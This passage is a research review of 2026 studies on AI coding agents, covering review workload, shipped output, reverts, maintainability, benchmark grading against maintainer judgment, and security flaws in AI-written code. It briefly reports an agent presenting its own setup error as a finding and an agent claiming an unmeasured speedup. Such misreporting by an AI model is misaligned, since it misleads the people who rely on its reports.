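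Adopting AI for code review may not be enough to make the workload manageable. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This does not show that AI review saves no time, because overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to turn to AI.

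In the same survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This could be a better use of human attention if AI reliably catches simple mistakes. But 56% said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and more developers agreed than disagreed that authors discuss designs with them less in advance. Reviewers may therefore first see a questionable design when the code is already finished. Developers rated moving work back to authors, such as having them check a change before asking a colleague to review it, among the most helpful measures. Only 9% of those invited gave usable responses, and people frustrated with review may have been more likely to respond.

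### From code to finished software

Chen and Stratton tested whether additional code turns into completed work, using 300 million work events from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Their difference-in-differences design compares firms that adopted AI at different times between January 2021 and March 2026. They argue that adoption dates depended partly on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots took, which probably had little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

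Across the 718 firms, AI assistants had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These are averages for whole firms, including employees who hardly used the tools, so they probably understate the effect on regular users.

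Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and larger projects that teams marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. Teams mark a task as resolved once its code is in use. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. A worthwhile gain of, for example, 8% would still fit the data, but it would be much smaller than the increase in code.

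Chen and Stratton tested whether teams had finished the same number of tasks but chosen harder ones. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and the average predicted time did not change. This makes a large shift toward harder work less likely, though predictions based on past tasks may miss improvements in what teams deliver.

Chen and Stratton trace the gap between code and finished work to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revisions. On revisions, He and colleagues found a different result, with no additional review rounds for AI-authored pull requests. However, they compare AI-authored pull requests with others inside one firm that was already relying heavily on AI, while Chen and Stratton measure how whole firms changed.

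All these figures come from the August 2026 version of the paper. Chen and Stratton updated it in November with a somewhat different sample of 655 firms and data through August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The additional months matter because firms were rapidly adopting stronger agents.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern in public software projects. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026 and matched each AI adopter with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, which reduces the risk that the comparison group was also using AI. The controls also had to be active on the matching date, since people often adopt a tool when they are about to program a lot.

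For developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work unattended, the estimated increases were:

| Measure | Level relative to no AI adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that developers package for users, rose by 30%. The effect on commits is far larger than the 20% that Chen and Stratton found for agents. Demirer and colleagues track individual users rather than whole firms and add up the effects of several generations of tools. Public projects may also have fewer approval steps than company software.

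Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. In a standard form with equal weights, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}Q^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where Q is the output of the previous stage, such as code, H is human effort, such as review, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If Q and H both start at 1 and AI doubles the code while human effort stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a large gain in one stage can have a small effect on the final result.

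Demirer and colleagues estimated σ from the same shrinking gains it is supposed to explain, so its low value is not independent evidence that people are the bottleneck. A similar pattern could appear if AI writes more lines for the same function or if developers put more changes into each release. Quartz (2026) also notes that code written today may ship weeks or months later. Autonomous agents only became widely available in mid-2025, so some of their output may not have reached users by the end of the study.

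More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. According to the summary of this result in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, neither downloads nor user reviews kept pace with releases.

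A growing share of new apps also failed to reach a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of these apps are poor or whether good apps are harder to find among so many new ones. Total use can also understate improvements in quality, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may replace another one. Software for internal company use never appears in an app store, and it could be valuable even with only a few dozen users.

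### What a revert rate captures

As AI use grew in the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts, a possible sign of faulty code, stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of pull requests. LeadDev reports a similar result from a University of Chicago study of Cursor's agent. Organizations that made the agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than similar organizations that did not, with no significant rise in reverts soon after merging. That comparison had 24 organizations in one group and only eight in the other.

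These flat rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can miss faults that take months to appear or that only slow down future work. Rapid growth in output also lowers the rate, because reverts lag behind the changes they undo. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in March and 1,500 in April, and its developers revert 2% of each month's changes one month later. April then has 20 reverts among 1,500 changes, or 1.3%, even though the code is no better than before. At the company with the order to double output, the estimated number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so engineers had more reverts to deal with even though reverts fell relative to output.

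He and colleagues found that reverts did not become a larger share of a developer's own pull requests after the developer adopted AI. But this measure can miss faulty AI-written code, because the person who reverts a change may not be the person who wrote it. If an engineer who doesn't use AI reverts a colleague's faulty AI-written code, the revert counts toward the engineer's total, not the colleague's. The company-wide revert rate avoids this problem, though it can't show whether the faulty changes came from AI.

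Developers can also fix a fault without reverting the change that caused it. Jellyfish found that bug fixes made up a larger share of pull requests at companies with high AI adoption, with no comparable increase in reverts. It takes this as a sign that AI is not causing widespread major quality problems. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if AI introduced more small bugs and developers patched them. Agents make patches quick to write, so developers may now patch some faulty changes that they would once have reverted.

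He and colleagues tried to test for this by looking for bug fixes soon after a merge. In the seven days after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after another pull request. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so authors seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs. The test has an important gap because it misses fixes by other people and doesn't show whether a fix concerned the same code.

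Faros AI, another engineering analytics company, reports much worse results. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites its data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose 242.7% as teams moved from low to high AI adoption. Incidents are closer than reverts to the failures customers notice. But *What Will Replace Pull Requests* (2026) explains that Faros compared each organization's periods of lowest and highest adoption. Without a comparison group, the increase could also reflect new products, more users or better incident reporting, so it is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect. It is still a reason to measure incidents in controlled studies.

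If many projects stopped using pull requests, studies based on new ones would miss some of the most AI-dependent software. *What Will Replace Pull Requests* describes Delta, a tool from the software company Zed in which developers write, review and merge changes inside conversations with agents. Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and by September 16, 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes there.

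### Is AI-assisted code harder to maintain?

Code that works at release can still be difficult to change a year later. *Echoes of AI*, the trial with the small Java application, tested in its second part how easily other people could change AI-assisted and handwritten code. Each new participant, working without AI, extended a randomly assigned solution from the first group, so differences in skill should not have favored either kind of code.

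The developers who inherited AI-assisted code were not significantly slower, and the code they produced was not significantly worse. The researchers measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that deducts points for more than 25 kinds of features that make code hard to understand, and also measured how much of the code the tests covered. A further statistical analysis suggested that any benefits for later developers were small at most and very uncertain. There was weak evidence that CodeHealth was slightly better when the original author habitually used AI.

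The lead researcher works for CodeScene, which developed the CodeHealth score, but the result does not depend on that score alone, because completion times also showed no significant difference. A bigger limitation is that the experiment took place in late 2024, before agents became common, so most participants probably still wrote or closely read much of their code.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a difference-in-differences study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, found that the tool increased development speed in the short term and code complexity in the long term. Complex code tends to be harder to understand and change, so this finding seems to conflict with the trial.

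The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The trial tested one round of changes to a small application, while the Cursor study followed real projects as changes accumulated. If each AI-assisted change made the next one 1% harder, a single-round trial would almost certainly miss the effect, but the effort per change would be 2.7 times as high after 100 changes. The trial also gave everyone the same feature to build, so it could not detect harm from adding more code or features than people would have written by hand. Its researchers name excessive code as a risk for future studies.

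The complexity could also be real but matter less than it appears to. The Cursor study examined the code itself, while participants in the trial had to work with it. A more complex program may take no longer to extend if the next developer only has to change a small part of it. Agents may also handle complicated code better than people do, although Becker and colleagues' participants in early 2025 reported the opposite for large projects.

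The Cursor study was also not randomized, so projects may have adopted the tool just as they were entering a period of ambitious growth, which could make their code more complex with or without AI. The trial gives better evidence about cause and effect for a small change made with a 2024 assistant. The Cursor study is more relevant to a large project that has used agents for a year, and its result is a good reason not to assume that the trial's reassuring finding applies to such projects.

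The short-lived speed gain in the Cursor study also contrasts with results at the company under orders to double output, where the gain was still growing after nine months. Better models, paid staff and automated review may have helped the company avoid a slowdown. Nine months may also have been too short for a slowdown to appear, especially since much of the gain came in new repositories, which had little old code to maintain.

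## Code and other work that passes a test but is not accepted

Company records show which changes people merged, but most published scores for AI agents come from benchmarks with hidden tests. These tests leave out much of what a maintainer or a paying client looks for, and several 2026 studies measure how much difference that makes.

### How an automatic grader works

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that a developer has already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the developer's fix, and submits a patch (a set of edits to the code). The grader resets the project's test files, so any tests that the agent wrote or changed don't affect the result, and then runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix,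 so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second group passed before the fix and should still pass, so they check whether the patch broke something else. A patch counts as correct if it passes all the tests in both groups.

In the earlier export button example, a patch passes if large files now export and the old tests on small files still succeed. It would pass even if the agent had copied the whole export function, changed one line in the copy and used the copy only for large files. Anyone changing the export format later would then have to do it in two places. The grader doesn't check for duplicated code, nor does it check whether the patch follows the project's conventions, works on inputs that no test covers or introduces a security vulnerability.

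The tests can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests required details missing from the task description, so correct patches failed, and others checked too little, so incomplete patches passed.

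Broken tasks can make a score too low or too high. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

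### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR published a study of how maintainers judge patches that have passed an automatic grader. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches for the same issues, all of which the projects had already merged.

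The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They reviewed each one on GitHub, in a private copy of the project restored to its state at the time of the issue, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, all of which had previously been merged. Most of the rejected patches were close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to something they would merge, and they rated around 85% of them at 80% or more. Much of the disagreement between maintainers therefore seems to be about final details.

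This matters for the AI patches because a maintainer who turns down a third of acceptable human work would presumably turn down some acceptable AI work too. METR corrects for this by dividing by the human rate:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted patch}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The grader's scores don't need this adjustment, because all the human patches pass the grader.

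After the adjustment, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than their grader scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The models passed the grader on about 56% of the 95 tasks, so the adjusted gap means that maintainers would have rejected a little under half of the passing patches for reasons other than ordinary disagreement among reviewers.

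The adjustment is reasonable, but it depends on a sample of only 47 human patches. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so a raw score of 34% could become an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The gap is large enough that it would probably remain if they did, and it appeared in all three projects.

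The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the grader, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch. The mildest was poor code quality, which covers wordy code, bad style and departures from the project's standards. A more serious reason was that the patch resolved the issue but broke other code. The most serious was that the patch failed at its core function, meaning it had bugs or didn't resolve the issue, even though it passed every test.

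The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader on 51 tasks, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus barely raised the share of acceptable patches, but it produced working patches with poor code quality on many tasks where the earlier model had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

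A rising benchmark score may reflect real progress even if the code isn't yet good enough to merge. A patch that works but is badly written is more useful than one that doesn't work, because a maintainer can ask for a cleaner version.

The agents in the study had one attempt at each patch and no chance to revise it after comments. Human contributors usually do revise, and the study used the final versions of their patches. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompts or some feedback could fix many of the problems. The gap is best read as an estimate of how much a benchmark score overstates the share of patches that a project could merge without changes.

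Other features of the design favored either the human patches or the AI patches. The projects' testing tools don't work on such old versions of the code, so the maintainers couldn't run automatic checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed tests. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap. METR helped the agents by deleting leftover debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. It also counted every patch that failed the grader as unacceptable. METR checked this assumption on the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch.

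The study's main limitation is now the age of its models. The newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, and code quality was already improving within the study. The 24-point gap is good evidence about agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, but nobody has repeated the comparison with maintainers using models from late 2026.

### Do agents change too much?

A common complaint about AI-written patches is that they change more than the task requires, which makes them harder to review. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 test-passing patches by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who fixed the issue.

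To find out whether the extra lines were needed, Goel and colleagues split each patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, then undid one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if every test still passed. They graded the developers' patches the same way.

Tests made up 61% of the extra material on SWE-bench Verified and documentation 13%, and a reviewer may welcome both. In an average agent patch, 88.7% of the code blocks were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and three left significantly more, all of them versions of Google's Gemini Flash. On DeepSWE, a benchmark with longer tasks in five programming languages, agents and developers were about equal, at 79.7% and 78.5%, but most of the extra edits there were program code.

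This is a better result for agents than the length of their patches suggests, but it relies on the same tests whose gaps caused problems in METR's study. A block that guards against a rare input looks unneeded if no test uses that input. Goel and colleagues therefore had a model write small scripts that called the changed code with other inputs. They also counted a block as needed if undoing it changed the program's behavior in the same way as the developer's patch. By this stricter standard, agents were 4.5 points behind developers instead of 2.3 points ahead. The stricter standard probably favors developers, since it uses their patches to define correct behavior. Together, the two results are decent evidence that current agents don't add much more unneeded code than people do, but they don't establish which group adds less.

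About 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded by the first standard. This code is still a concern because 89% of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues probed changed what the program did, for instance by raising an error on inputs similar to those in the issue. A reviewer has to decide whether each change is an improvement without help from the benchmark's tests.

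Unneeded code is hard to remove from agents' patches. Agents wrote 83% of it as part of the fix itself, and only 4% was left over from debugging. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to audit their own patches, the agents found 36% of the unneeded code, but about a third of what they flagged was needed. Automatic pruning, guided by the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones, removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. After pruning, 11% of the patches no longer resolved the task.

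The tests that agents add are surprisingly good at catching bugs. Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs into patched code. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught some bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. But agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and they seldom ran a test both before and after the fix to show that the fix made it pass.

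### Performance fixes that maintainers merged

Tests are a particularly weak check on changes meant to make a program faster. Slow code usually gives the right answer, so a test that only checks the answer also passes on the original code. Such a test can show that the agent broke something, but not that the program got faster.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,262 performance fixes that six agents proposed in 582 public code repositories. The agents changed tests in 37% of these fixes, but only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark. Even a performance test may be weak evidence of the claimed speedup, as in one fix to the scheduling software Cal.com. The agent Devin claimed to have cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, but its test only required the calculation to take less than 2 seconds. A maintainer suggested a limit of 1 second,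 which code 14 times slower than Devin claimed would still meet. The maintainers merged the fix 1.1 hours after Devin proposed it, and nobody reported measuring the speed again.

To find out whether merged fixes deliver what they claim, Qi and colleagues ran 30 of them that had changed a test.

| Result for 30 merged performance fixes | Number |
|---|---|
| Met the criterion for delivering the improvement | 18 |
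| Faster, but by less than claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain, or slower | 9 |

In 14 of the 30, the program also behaved differently on inputs the tests didn't cover. A change in behavior isn't always a fault, but someone who asks for faster code normally expects the same results. The sample is small, so the share of merged fixes that deliver could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

These results also raise doubts about METR's use of maintainers as the standard for good code. Maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed tests, but the maintainers here merged many fixes that didn't work as described. They also rejected some that did work. Qi and colleagues managed to run 23 of the rejected fixes and found the claimed improvement in six, though they ran each only three times and mostly on test data that agents had built.

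Maintainers relied more on their experience with an agent than on the evidence when deciding whether to merge its fix. They accepted 70% of fixes from agents with a good record in the repository, compared with 31% to 37% from agents without one. Fixes that came with tests of any kind were no more likely to be accepted. Trusting a contributor with a good record saves time, and maintainers did the same with people long before agents existed. However, the only reliable way to check a claim about speed is to measure it in repeated runs under controlled conditions.

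### Freelance projects

Most paid work has no automatic tests. For a floor plan, an animation or a product design, the usual check is whether the client accepts it. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, applies roughly this standard to AI agents. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers. The projects range from architecture and video to data analysis and web applications.

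The agent has to produce the complete deliverable. Human evaluators compare it with the work of a professional paid for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's, by the standard of what a reasonable client would accept.

| Agent's model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
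| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder, however, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), which reports tests of Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. The best result rose from 6 of the 240 projects to about 99 in thirteen months.

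When the benchmark launched, lead researcher Mantas Mazeika told Tech Brew (2025) that agents could not yet automate people's jobs but that things might look very different in five years. The change came much sooner, at least on this benchmark. Chance can't explain the rise, because the margin of error on a score of 41% from 240 projects is only about 6 points either way. Some of the rise may be due to better software around the models, since the Center for AI Safety gave the July models stronger tools for long tasks. This makes little difference to a client, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

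An all-or-nothing measure can also rise suddenly while the underlying quality improves more steadily. Suppose an agent must meet all ten of a project's requirements and has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 70%, it completes 2.8% of projects. At 92%, it completes 43%. Real requirements are neither equal nor independent, but the example shows that agents could have received the low 2025 score while already doing much of each project well, and that fixing the last few faults can raise the score sharply.

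The automation rate has no adjustment like METR's. If a second professional did the same project, their work would presumably not always match the first's, so human-level performance may correspond to a score well below 100%. If so, 41.3% is closer to the human level than it appears.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not imply that AI could take over a whole profession. Freelancers also talk to clients, find out what they want and revise the work, so the 41% score does not mean that AI can do 41% of their jobs. A client who gives ten projects to an agent and gets four good results also has to inspect all ten to find the good ones.

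### Epoch AI's own work

The research organization Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its employees' work, which is less self-contained than a freelance project. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would have (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

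Epoch graded the models' work with a rubric based on its requirements for an employee's work. A score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This is worse than an incomplete result because it would mislead a reader who didn't check the setup. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still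 made a chart too crowded with information to read, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

Early weak results on the Remote Labor Index seem to have had similar causes. According to figures a reader posted under the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of failures were due to work below a professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed deliverables. These figures appear to describe the agents of 2025, so they may not apply to Fable 5.2.

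In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for employees, even though these two led Epoch's index of general AI capabilities. This is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on freelance projects, because an agent can match a professional on two projects out of five and still be too unreliable to take over any recurring task, where an employer needs acceptable work nearly every time. Epoch's tasks also depend more on knowing the organization's habits and deciding what is worth doing than the freelance projects do.

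Epoch's scores may also understate progress because the set of tasks has changed. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models do well, the average score on the remaining tasks could stay flat even as AI does more of the work.

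## Security flaws in AI-written code

Most of the tests described so far are functional tests, which check whether a program does what its users want. Such tests rarely check for security flaws, which let an attacker make the program do something its users don't want.

A program that imports documents from a ZIP archive might save them in a folder called "uploads", using the file names stored in the archive. An attacker can name a file "../settings.txt", where the two dots mean "go up one folder". An unsafe importer then writes the file outside "uploads" and may overwrite the server's settings. A safe importer first checks that the file will end up inside the folder. Both importers handle ordinary names, such as "report.txt", identically, so a test that uses only such names won't reveal the flaw.

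*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake by an AI agent, Kimi-K3, which had to write an importer for archives of configuration files. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with corrupt archives without being asked. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the agent had used the default mode of a file-reading library, which lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects on the server, including one that writes to the disk. All four hidden attacks succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed both the functional and the security tests.

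### How the Last Secure Code Benchmark works

Wu and colleagues published the benchmark in October 2026. They started with 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from the public CVE catalogue and 35 that security experts adapted from their companies' Java code. For each one, they prepared the vulnerable project, a fixed version, functional tests, and security tests that attack the running program. The functional tests had to pass on both versions, while the attacks had to succeed on the vulnerable version and fail on the fixed one.

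They then created three tasks from each of the 150 vulnerabilities, 450 in total, by removing the function that had contained the vulnerability, the whole file, or a larger part of the project. Each task has a specification that describes what the missing code should do but does not mention security. Five experts checked that the specifications neither revealed the fix nor required the vulnerable design.

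Some older security tests only search the code for certain words, so an agent could pass them by adding the right comment. To exclude such tests, Wu and colleagues pasted each fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which left the program's behavior unchanged. They kept a task only if the security tests still failed.

The agent gets the project, the specification and the tools to build and run the code, but no internet access or human help. It has one attempt. The benchmark then runs the hidden tests and calculates the functional-and-secure rate:

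$$\text{functional-and-secure rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i \, S_i$$

Here N is the number of tasks, F is 1 if the code passes all the functional tests, S is 1 if it passes all the security tests, and each is 0 otherwise. A task counts only if both F and S are 1. Security tests alone would be a poor measure, because a program that does nothing could pass them.

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Functional and secure, with a reminder |
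|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not tested |

Fable 5 wrote working code for 410 tasks, but 297 of those solutions were open to attack. Checking only whether the code worked would not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

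The last column comes from a second experiment, which added one sentence to the prompt asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. For three of the four models tested, the rate rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little change in how often the code worked. So the rates in the main experiment were low partly because the prompts didn't ask for secure code. The reminder takes almost no effort and is clearly worth including, but more than half of the solutions still failed with it.

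Agents did best on memory safety, which means not reading or writing outside the memory a program has set aside. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at these tasks were functional and secure, compared with 2.4% for tasks where a server must refuse to fetch certain addresses or files and 0.7% for tasks where it must withhold information. The check needed for memory safety is often a normal part of careful programming, such as stopping a loop when a list is empty.

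In one of the information tasks, which involves a tool that lists a program's components, all six models coded a password setting in the same style as the neighboring settings. As a result, the password appeared in reports that the tool's users publish. The fix is small, but it requires recognizing that this setting differs from the others and considering who will read the report.

### What a rate of 25% means

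The benchmark has no human baseline. The original code can't serve as one because Wu and colleagues chose places where it was vulnerable, so it would automatically score 0%. A fair comparison would give the same specifications to developers who had never seen the projects. These developers might also miss many of the flaws, especially if nobody mentioned security.

Asare and colleagues provide limited evidence from an older model, GitHub Copilot. They gave it scenarios in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. According to Kadam, Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix, but did so less consistently than a human developer would.

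Wu and colleagues also favored the hardest CVE cases, judged by how many files and lines the fix changed and by the size of the project, while covering many kinds of flaws. The result therefore does not mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. If one in 20 ordinary tasks offered an opportunity for a serious flaw, and an agent introduced a flaw in 75% of those, about 4% of its changes would be vulnerable. The real share of such tasks is unknown, but many changes, such as rewording a menu, hardly affect security.

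Contamination from training data usually raises benchmark scores, but here it may have lowered them, because the code a model memorized may be the vulnerable version. Experts who examined failed attempts found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original public code, including its flaw. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was only 17.8% on the Java tasks, which came from company code. But those tasks also included more of the hardest kinds of flaws, so they don't isolate the effect of memorization.

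Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests on which it was compared with other models. It came third, so its role in writing the tests did not obviously help it. A more important concern is that the specifications may have been unfair. In the password task, the specification said that the group of settings appears in the reports, which an agent could reasonably have taken to include the password. The near-zero rate for withholding information is based on only eight vulnerabilities of that kind, so it deserves less weight than the overall result.

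If the three versions of each task are treated as one observation, the 150 separate vulnerabilities give a rate of 25% a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The order of the leading models is therefore uncertain, but the margin is too small to explain the gap of more than 60 points between the share of code that works and the share that is also secure. The models are from mid-2026, and the result isn't direct evidence about their successors, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

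### Earlier benchmarks and newer results

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot programming scenarios built around high-risk flaws, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. BaxBench, from 2025, asked models to write the server side of web applications and then attacked the programs that worked. The attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs. SusVibes gave coding agents tasks from real code repositories. Most of their working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

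Kadam, who summarizes these results, also ran SusVibes with current models in 2026. The leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. Fable 5 did so on 66% of tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so both figures could be correct, and the gap between them shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Kadam also found that, across thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more secure code.

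The security company Veracode has run a simpler test several times. It gives models ordinary programming tasks with no security instructions and checks the code for four kinds of flaws. In its 2025 study, 45% of the generated code contained a known flaw. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the average pass rate at 56% and described it as unchanged. In October 2026 the average rose to 62%, with flaws in the other 38% of tasks. Veracode (2026) called this the first meaningful gain since 2025.

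*AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) points out that the gain was uneven. Models avoided weak cryptography 87.4% of the time and SQL injection 83.7% of the time, and both rates had barely moved since July. In SQL injection, an attacker slips commands into a database query. The pass rate for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, rose only from 15% to 18%. Most of the improvement must have come from the fourth kind, log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records.

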